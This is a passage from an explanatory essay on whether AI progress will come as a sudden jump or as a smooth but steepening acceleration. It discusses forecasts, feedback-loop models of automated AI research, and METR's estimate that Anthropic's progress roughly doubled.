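The 3% covers only the most extreme scenario, in which the small team succeeds before any larger, better-funded group has built powerful AI, and other developers haven't deliberately held back for a long time. Byrnes allows up to two years, so the 3% isn't Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that Byrnes is right. Greenblatt also said that he would give a slightly higher number in an actual forecast, out of respect for people who disagree with him.

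He equates two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase (20-fold a year) in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. He warns that the figure may not mean much if current methods have limits that more computing power can't overcome. A two-year jump would lengthen the time horizon 11-fold if the trend is one doubling every seven months, or about 100-fold if it is one every 3.6 months. If the jump happened now, agents would immediately have the abilities those trends predict for the end of 2028.

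Greenblatt doubts that a small team would be first, because he expects developers to achieve each new ability with a lot of computing power before they learn to achieve it with less. Suppose an early version of a method needs a thousand chips and the finished version needs one. A large company could run the early version while the small team was still trying to improve it. Like Christiano, he expects poor versions of a technology to come before good ones.

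He counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress, because that view predicted it and Yudkowsky's did not, but he thinks this evidence favours gradual progress by only about two to one. Someone who gave a sudden takeoff a 50% chance should therefore lower it to 33%, and someone who gave it 90% should lower it to 82%.

Greenblatt's view also doesn't require language models to be enough on their own. If artificial general intelligence arrives before 2035, he put the chance that it comes basically from scaling up language models at about 65%. For superintelligence, his estimate was about 30%. So he thinks a new method may well be necessary but probably won't arrive as a large jump.

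### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers disagree about this too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 21 clearly answered the question about the path to automated AI research, and that 12 of those 21 expected existing trends to continue until AI can match human AI researchers.

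The other nine expected major obstacles. One interviewee spoke of a "quantum leap", but there is no count of how many of the nine thought progress would require one. The sample is also small and far from random, since 157 of the 182 people the team invited did not take part. Even with a random sample of 21, the true share who see a clear path could be anywhere from about 36% to 76%. Claude categorized the interviewees from their transcripts, which may have added some errors.

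Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while the academics were more divided. Interviewees explained the difference by saying that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, that their employees have seen earlier doubts proved wrong, and that the companies have a financial reason to exaggerate.

One professor who saw no obstacle described AI research as an enormous search through decisions about how to build and train a model. The professor thought that, with enough computing power, AI could carry out that search and keep improving its own performance. Sceptics thought AI would first need a breakthrough in memory, creativity or research taste. A PhD student argued that the most valuable ideas are rare exceptions, whereas models tend to learn what is typical.

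Field says the most common reason for doubting that AI would soon improve itself was that general intelligence might require a sudden breakthrough. These sceptics weren't necessarily predicting a jump, because someone who thinks a breakthrough is necessary but sees no sign of one should expect less from AI by 2028. A researcher at a leading company, by contrast, described a threshold on an otherwise clear path. He argued that once models can judge their own answers well enough, progress will no longer have to wait for people.

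### What would count against a jump

No number of uneventful years can disprove a prediction that the jump is always still to come. Byrnes's range does have an end, but if the jump were equally likely in every year from 2030 to 2050, half the original probability would still remain in 2040. Some of the other claims can be tested much sooner.

A language model that ran a research programme or built a large company without human help would refute Byrnes's claim that such models can't do these things. If developers found a brain-like method that did impressive work but was still short of superintelligence after several years and hundreds of person-years of effort, he would be wrong about how little work it takes to get from such a method to superintelligence. Yudkowsky said he would accept that events looked much more like Christiano's prediction if AI became so widespread that it clearly caused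 world output to grow 10% in a year.

The sceptics interviewed wanted to see better judgment from AI models. One would take runaway self-improvement more seriously if models got better at evaluating research ideas, including in fields they hadn't trained on. Another wanted an AI to propose a new approach to the later stages of training and show that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters. If models reached these milestones through a series of modest improvements, the case that getting there requires a sudden breakthrough would be much weaker.

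Evidence for a jump would be a system that made at least two years of progress at once, on a measure both sides had chosen beforehand. Both sides would also need to know about unreleased models. If a company kept several generations of AI to itself and then released the latest one, the public would see a jump even though the company's staff had seen steady progress. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research to themselves.

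## The case that progress can become very fast without a jump

AI progress could also become extremely fast without a sudden jump. People who expect this mostly agree with Christiano that each system will be only modestly better than the one before, but they think the gaps between improvements will keep shrinking as AI does more of the research behind them.

### How steep a smooth curve can be

Tom Davidson, who now works at the research organisation Forethought, made an early version of this argument in 2023. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. If the second system needs G times as much effective compute as the first, and effective compute grows g-fold each year, the answer in years is

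log G / log g

| Extra effective compute needed (G) | Growing 5-fold a year | Growing 20-fold a year | Growing 100-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 9 months | 6 months |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 3.1 years | 2 years |

Effective compute grows smoothly in every cell of the table, so monthly measurements would show no jump. Yet at the faster rates in the top row, AI would go from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them within a year.

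Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year by then, and could grow 100-fold. His best guess for G was 10,000, but he took much smaller values seriously. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and tripling both the size of a model and its training data takes about ten times as much compute. On the other hand, AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so it may manage the first fifth of tasks long before the last. People may have automated most of the mental work that anyone did in 1700 without getting close to automating the rest.

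Assuming no sudden steps, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would cross the whole range in less than a year, and about a 60% chance that it would do so in less than five years. These estimates describe what AI could do. He expected people to take about ten years to put AI to work on nearly all of these tasks, with shorter delays in AI research.

### The research feedback loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use "software" to mean everything in AI development except the chips: the model's design, the training methods, the data and the tools around the model. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI does more of the research, and the research produces better software. Part of this loop already exists. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff at first wrote code themselves, then copied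 in short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could edit whole files.

Most technologies help to improve themselves in some way, as when engineers use computers to design new computer chips. This feedback loop makes progress accelerate only if the help grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) produces r doublings of software quality. One doubling of quality then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If AI does all the research, doubling the quality also doubles the amount of research done each month, for example because the same chips can run twice as many copies. So each doubling takes

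2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, this factor is 0.89 and the doublings speed up. If r is 0.7, it is 1.35 and they slow down. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes one month:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 months | 10 months |
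| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | 87 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times better. With r at 1.2, the formula reaches infinite quality after about nine months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also expect the strength of the loop to change over time, so an acceleration could be real but temporary.

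A low r doesn't rule out fast progress at the start either. With r at 0.7, software still becomes 16 times better in the first six and a half months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number", which plays the same role as k in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. Progress can be rapid even when the loop is too weak to amplify itself, and the loop can become strong enough to do so before anyone sees progress speed up. We therefore can't tell from the pace of progress in 2026 alone whether progress will keep accelerating.

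### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson looked at software in several fields. In image recognition, for example, the best algorithms of 2017 needed an eighteenth as much computing power to run as those of 2012 for the same results, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They measured research effort by the number of people working in the field. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. If so, the first AI able to do all AI research could produce far better AI within months, using the same chips.

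Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to GPT-2's level by a factor of about 700. On that measure, r was above 1 if cumulative research effort grew less than 700-fold in the same period. But GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, and reaching its level with less computing power is not the same as improving the best models.

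They also mention that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research effort, and that studies of AI algorithms find diminishing returns too. These results are still compatible with an r above 1, because they describe what happens when the research workforce stays the same size, while in the feedback loop the workforce grows every time the software improves.

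### Whether computing power for experiments is the bottleneck

The main objection to an r above 1, which Erdil raised, is that extra researchers achieve little without more computing power for experiments. If a company has a million AI researchers but only enough chips for a hundred experiments, most of the researchers will be waiting.

This can reverse the result. Suppose software became 700 times better while researchers' total work grew 30-fold and the computing power used for experiments grew 1,000-fold (the last two figures are invented). If only people's work counts as research effort, r is 1.9 and the loop speeds up. If people and computing power matter equally, the combined effort grew about 170-fold, and each doubling of it produced about 1.3 doublings of software. That would be enough to speed up the loop if computing power grew as fast as the AI workforce. But if the number of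 chips is now fixed, doubling the AI workforce multiplies the combined effort by only 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 22% longer than the last, so progress slows down.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If every doubling of software quality also doubled the number of experiments, each doubling in the example would take 14% less time than the last, and progress would accelerate again. This depends on whether a method that works on a small model usually works on a large one. If it does, researchers can test most ideas with little computing power. If they can only find out by training a model almost as large as the best ones, experiments will continue to need a lot of computing power, because the best models keep growing.

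Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their economic model gave conflicting results, and with so little data it is hard to tell which version is right.

Training time could also slow the loop, since a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson think better algorithms could shorten training runs. But whatever part of an efficiency gain a company uses to finish sooner can't also go toward training a better model.

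AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumes that once AI has automated coding, faster coding will help less and less because an AI company will run short of computing power for experiments. Progress will then depend on "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, pick good experiments and learn from the results. A company with better taste learns more from the same number of experiments. If taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of AI's abilities can take less time than the last, even without more chips.

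The model's simulations range from superintelligence arriving within months of a superhuman AI researcher to an acceleration that fades until the company gets more computing power. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within one year of an automated coder (an AI able to replace a company's entire coding staff) and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years.

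### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on how much AI is already speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also gave them measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

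In the central measurement, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before then. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate includes internal models because public models alone could suggest a single step instead of a faster trend.

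METR also drew on evidence it can't publish when it judged the overall speed-up to be about twofold. It was comparing the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on these tasks matches progress on real work.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR also warns that the earlier rate of progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive, and that the strongest models are nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks.

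With some confidence, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the speed-up. Its guess that AI accounts for about 80% applies only to the current acceleration, because it thinks factors unrelated to AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

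Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

There are reasons both to trust and to doubt METR's independence. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticises redactions.

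An earlier disagreement shows how much wording can matter when the public can't see the data. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic's mid-July models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

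### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra takes three steps to reach her estimate that researchers must work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress.

If computing power and better software used to contribute equally to progress, software would have to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. This assumes computing power keeps growing at its old rate. If software used to contribute two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

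Second, suppose researchers and experiments matter equally for improving software, and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster. Then making researchers n times as fast makes software progress only √n times as fast. For software progress to be two to three times as fast, researchers would have to be four to nine times as fast.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, each improvement takes more work than it otherwise would have, which raises Cotra's figure to about ten.

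Anthropic staff's informal estimate of twelvefold fits this well, but it is weak support. METR's May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026) found that the company's staff survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions had wording problems, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to answer similar surveys accurately.

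Data on code supports a more modest figure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old code, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

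Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges Cotra's second step. If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing power so that they can test their extra ideas. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

If both inputs triple, software progress also triples, without anyone having to work nine times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, not METR's 80%. This roughly follows from the exponents, because labour accounts for 55% of the gain when both inputs grow by the same factor, and 55% of 80% is 44%.

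METR's finding is about computing power for training new models, not for research experiments, so it doesn't settle this. But Tadepalli infers the growth in research computing from Anthropic's incentives, and the company may not have had enough spare chips to act on them. If he is right, the acceleration will be harder to sustain, since a company can't move chips from other uses into research forever.

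### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's findings into an estimate that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was much more than they had expected by this date. A simple calculation gives almost the same number. If progress is a times as fast as before and AI causes a share s of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up is

1 + s × (a − 1)

With a = 1.9 and s = 0.8, the result is 1.72. Other values from the evidence above give quite different answers:

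| Overall speed-up | If AI causes 80% of the increase | If AI causes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternative analyses) | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's alternative analyses) | 2.52 | 1.95 |

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

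| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each extra point on the capability index | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago |
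| Davidson's simple model, assuming that software progress alone can sustain an acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Simulations from the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The last forecast moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because that suggests AI's contribution is growing more slowly. The forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

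The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on the METR assessment or on Anthropic's own figures. If those overstate AI's contribution, most of the forecasts will be too early. The mid-2028 forecast relies on staff estimates, which the group thinks may be too optimistic, but the group also suspects that the method's steady exponential growth is too slow. Several of the simple methods leave out the extra acceleration that further automation would bring, which would make their forecasts too late.

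Forecasts from models like these can also change by years when the data or assumptions change. In February 2026, before METR's assessment, Thomas Kwa built a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with eight parameters. It predicted 99% automation of AI research in around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

All the 2027 forecasts assume that no one substantially slows development on purpose. That assumption could easily prove wrong, since in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. If companies or governments deliberately delayed the next models, the absence of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

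### What forecasters thought in 2025

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a 2025 pilot study that asked how likely it was that six years of AI progress would be compressed into two. AI experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, gave 8%.

Making six years of progress in two years would take an average pace three times the old one. If METR is right, Anthropic made about 1.9 years of progress in the twelve months from October 2025. To reach six, it would need another 4.1 in the following twelve months, so its pace would have to roughly double again. Someone who expects the loop to strengthen quickly would predict roughly this, but the comparison is loose because the study covered AI progress in general and METR measured one company.

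Both groups thought such a large acceleration was unlikely but far from impossible. Their answers are now out of date because they predate most of the evidence from 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also described a wide range of outcomes as plausible. By 2030, progress could slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research.

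### The case against a sustained speed-up

The best argument against a sustained speed-up is that the feedback loop, though real, may be too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that would continue even if a company stopped adding people and chips. They calculate that this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added only about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on AI engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over ten points, productivity would rise 2.4-fold at 9% and fourfold at 15%.

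They describe this as a rough calculation, and its main input comes from the same kind of self-reports that METR distrusts. The benefit per point seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence of this, and Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's results that it has grown recently. So the loop may have been too weak at the time of the September estimate, but it could soon become strong enough.

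The growth could also stop once AI has found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Suppose a tree has 100 apples, and the robot can reach 30 of them. If it picks those in a day instead of a month, the harvest goes much faster that day, but the other 70 apples still take people as long as before. Progress stays fast only if developers keep building agents that can find harder improvements before the easier ones run out.

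METR found that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. This is consistent with progress becoming very fast without a jump. The "signs of life" could mean that the next models will contribute more.

Chips could become a tighter limit too. Progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing computing power, and shortages of electricity or money could slow that growth. AI might also get much better at tasks useful for AI research without improving as much at other work. Benchmark scores and the pace of AI research could then accelerate while most other useful output did not.

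METR (2026), a July note by two coauthors of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, lists these and other ways an acceleration could fizzle out. It concludes that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of them, and that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

Even a loop that can't sustain itself could make a big difference by 2028. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, the three years from October 2025 to October 2028 will contain six years of progress at the old rate. If the pace falls back to the old rate in October 2026, they will contain four, and if it keeps doubling every year, they will contain fourteen.

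## Whether a jump is real or comes from the measure

The same progress can look smooth on one measure and sudden on another. Suppose a task has 50 steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The agent's chance of finishing is p⁵⁰. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, that chance rises from 0.5% to about 60%. The number of steps the agent can complete with a 50% chance of success is

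ln 0.5 / ln p

which goes from about 7 to 69.

Here are five made-up models, each making half as many mistakes as the one before:

| Model | Success on one step | Success on the 50-step task | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| B | 95% | 8% | 14 |
| C | 97.5% | 28% | 27 |
| D | 98.75% | 53% | 55 |
| E | 99.4% | 73% | 111 |

Progress on single steps seems to be slowing, because each gain is half as large as the last. The length of task the models can complete doubles steadily. Success on the 50-step task is close to zero at first, then rises sharply and starts to level off. A company that tried Model A and didn't look again until Model D would think AI had suddenly learned to do the task.

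The example ignores agents' ability to notice and repair their mistakes. Repairing half its mistakes helps an agent exactly as much as making half as many, so better recovery can produce the same apparent jump. The effect disappears if success depends on a single hard step. When 49 steps are certain to succeed and the chance of getting the last one right rises from 10% to 30%, success on the whole task also rises from 10% to 30%.

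### Emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this effect in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, models across a wide range of sizes did little better than guessing, while still larger models did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that no one could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

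Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that more than 92% of the reported jumps on one large collection of tasks appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules, one of which gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

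Schaeffer and his coauthors did not claim that real emergent abilities are impossible. Their result also doesn't make exact scoring wrong, since an accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit. And even if a curve looks smooth after the fact, people may not have been able to predict it.

Later work tried to predict abilities from pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Its loss on a text of n tokens is

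L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Loss falls quite predictably as developers add data and computing power, so if it determined what a model could do, forecasters could predict abilities too.

The evidence is mixed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain level, even with scoring that gives partial credit. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks improved predictably in only 39% of cases. So forecasters can predict average performance fairly well, but often not performance on the task they care about. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*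 (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

Reinforcement learning has since made loss a worse guide. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on this later stage of training. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his post compares the two companies' models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are some of the figures for OpenAI's models, as given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post:

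| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concluded that loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, but not the most.

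### A scale without equal steps

Describing AI progress as "accelerating" or a "leap" requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale. If Alice gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and Bob gets 4, Alice is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't conclude that she is 50% better. The test measures only how well people answer its questions. This is a rough proxy for mathematical ability, which is usually enough to rank people but not to show how far apart they are.

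The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to solve this with the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve. With α at 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so they are three units apart. But those distances come from the S-shaped curve, which Epoch chose by convention. Lewis notes that a curve with straight sides fits the data about equally well.

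Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly small problem because it hardly changes the broad trend. He is more worried that people design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the newest models are best at. On average, they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Some of the index's acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models.

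The time horizon has a similar problem. Lewis found that each extra six percentage points on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so the same results form a nearly straight line when plotted as scores and an exponential when plotted as horizons. He suspects that the exponential comes from people rather than AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might take an hour to answer a question that would take someone else weeks of study, but few people would say the student was a hundred times better at maths.

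Taking the hours literally also has strange consequences. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is more than AI had achieved in total up to Opus 4.5, but it is only 1.3 doublings. The gap that Naam found between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI also looks smaller in doublings. A 33-fold difference in hours is five doublings, or about 30 percentage points by Lewis's conversion. That is still a big gap, but it sounds like one a few more models could close.

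Lewis also found a possible kink in METR's scale. METR's original tasks combined a set of very short actions with a set of longer tasks, and a longer task resembles a chain of short actions. As in the 50-step example, a small improvement on each action becomes a large improvement on the chain. So even steady progress would seem to speed up around 2024, when models had mastered the short set and moved on to the longer one.

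Epoch AI's data fit this explanation, but they also fit a real acceleration. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts on that benchmark and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't targeted such conditions. Lewis suggests that a single benchmark shows no acceleration because it can't drift towards what new models do well. He calls his evidence far from conclusive.

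### What can still be said about speed

Lewis accepts that scores can rank models, and we can learn quite a lot from the ranking alone. If one company's models reached a certain level in August and another's reached it in November, the first company was three months ahead on any scale that ranks models correctly, whatever the size of its units.

An abrupt change of pace also survives a change of scale. Suppose true capability is c and the published score is y = f(c), where f is some unknown smooth curve. The score then rises at a rate of

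dy/dt = f′(c) × dc/dt

Just before and just after a given date, c is almost the same, so f′(c) is too, and it cancels out when we divide one rate by the other. This means that if the pace of progress suddenly doubles on one smooth scale, it doubles on all of them. A finding of gradual acceleration over several years is much less secure, because stretching part of the scale could turn the curve into a straight line.

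This argument fails if the scale has a kink, as Lewis suspects METR's does. One way to check is to compare companies, because a kink should make each company's progress appear to speed up at the same score, even if they reach it at different times. OpenAI's models went from 127 to 142.5 on Anthropic's index in under seven months, between GPT-4o and o1. Anthropic's Sonnet models covered much of the same range, from 130 to 140.5, in eight months. That is about 16 points a year for Anthropic and at least 27 for OpenAI, so a kink at one score can't explain the whole difference. Lewis's other suggestion could still explain it, because OpenAI had reasoning models first and would have been the first to benefit from a set of benchmarks that favoured reasoning.

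Calling an advance "a big leap" is harder to defend. Lewis accepts that people can compare gaps of very different sizes. Most would agree that the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States. But when two gaps are similar in size, which one is larger depends on the measure. An early version of the Epoch index put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had been less impressed by GPT-5.

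METR called the move from Fable 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step". It was 4.8 points on Anthropic's index, compared with 4.7 for the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. METR's phrase may be fair, but a step of that size was ordinary for Anthropic in 2026.

### Whether Mythos was a step

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, began a line of models above the company's Opus models and looked like a jump. Mowshowitz says that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress took a single step at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. That argument became implausible when METR's assessment of Anthropic added scores for internal models, which kept rising faster than the old trend. The estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

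The internal models' results rule out a jump followed by a return to the old pace, but not a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same pretrained models. If so, those two add little independent evidence.

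Kaplan's post, published a month after METR's assessment, makes a simple check possible. The models in the last two rows all came after Mythos Preview, so a step at Mythos can't affect those two rates:

| Anthropic's models | Change in the capability index | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, June 2024 to February 2025 | 130 to 140.5 | 16 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, June to November 2026 | 169.9 to 179.4 | 23 |
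| Fable 5 to the best internal model, June to November 2026 | 169.9 to 186.3 | 39 |

The first row shows the earlier pace for comparison. Progress after Mythos was faster than that even among public models, and more than twice as fast with the internal model included. Five months is a short period and each rate depends on just two models, so the exact figures mean little, but the faster pace supports METR's view.

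Any step was also fairly small. If Mythos had produced all of the extra progress in METR's central estimate, it would have put Anthropic about eleven months ahead of the old trend. At the top of METR's range, the lead would have been a little under two years, which would be impressive for one release but less than a jump of several years.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a blogger's running page of comments that began in 2024 and now covers METR's assessment, suggests that Anthropic may have sped up because it benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's pace of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company has had only one doubling. If so, AI help with research explains much less of Anthropic's speed-up than METR thinks.

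Pretraining loss is a partial test, because reinforcement learning barely affects it. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) and Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250). Among public models, it then fell at almost the same rate, to 0.237 with Fable 5.2 in November. But the best internal model had reached 0.225 that month, a rate of about 0.043 a year. So Anthropic's pretraining seems to have sped up in 2026 as well, and the late arrival of reinforcement learning can't explain that. It could still explain the change in late 2025, and METR also thinks factors other than AI help contributed to that change.

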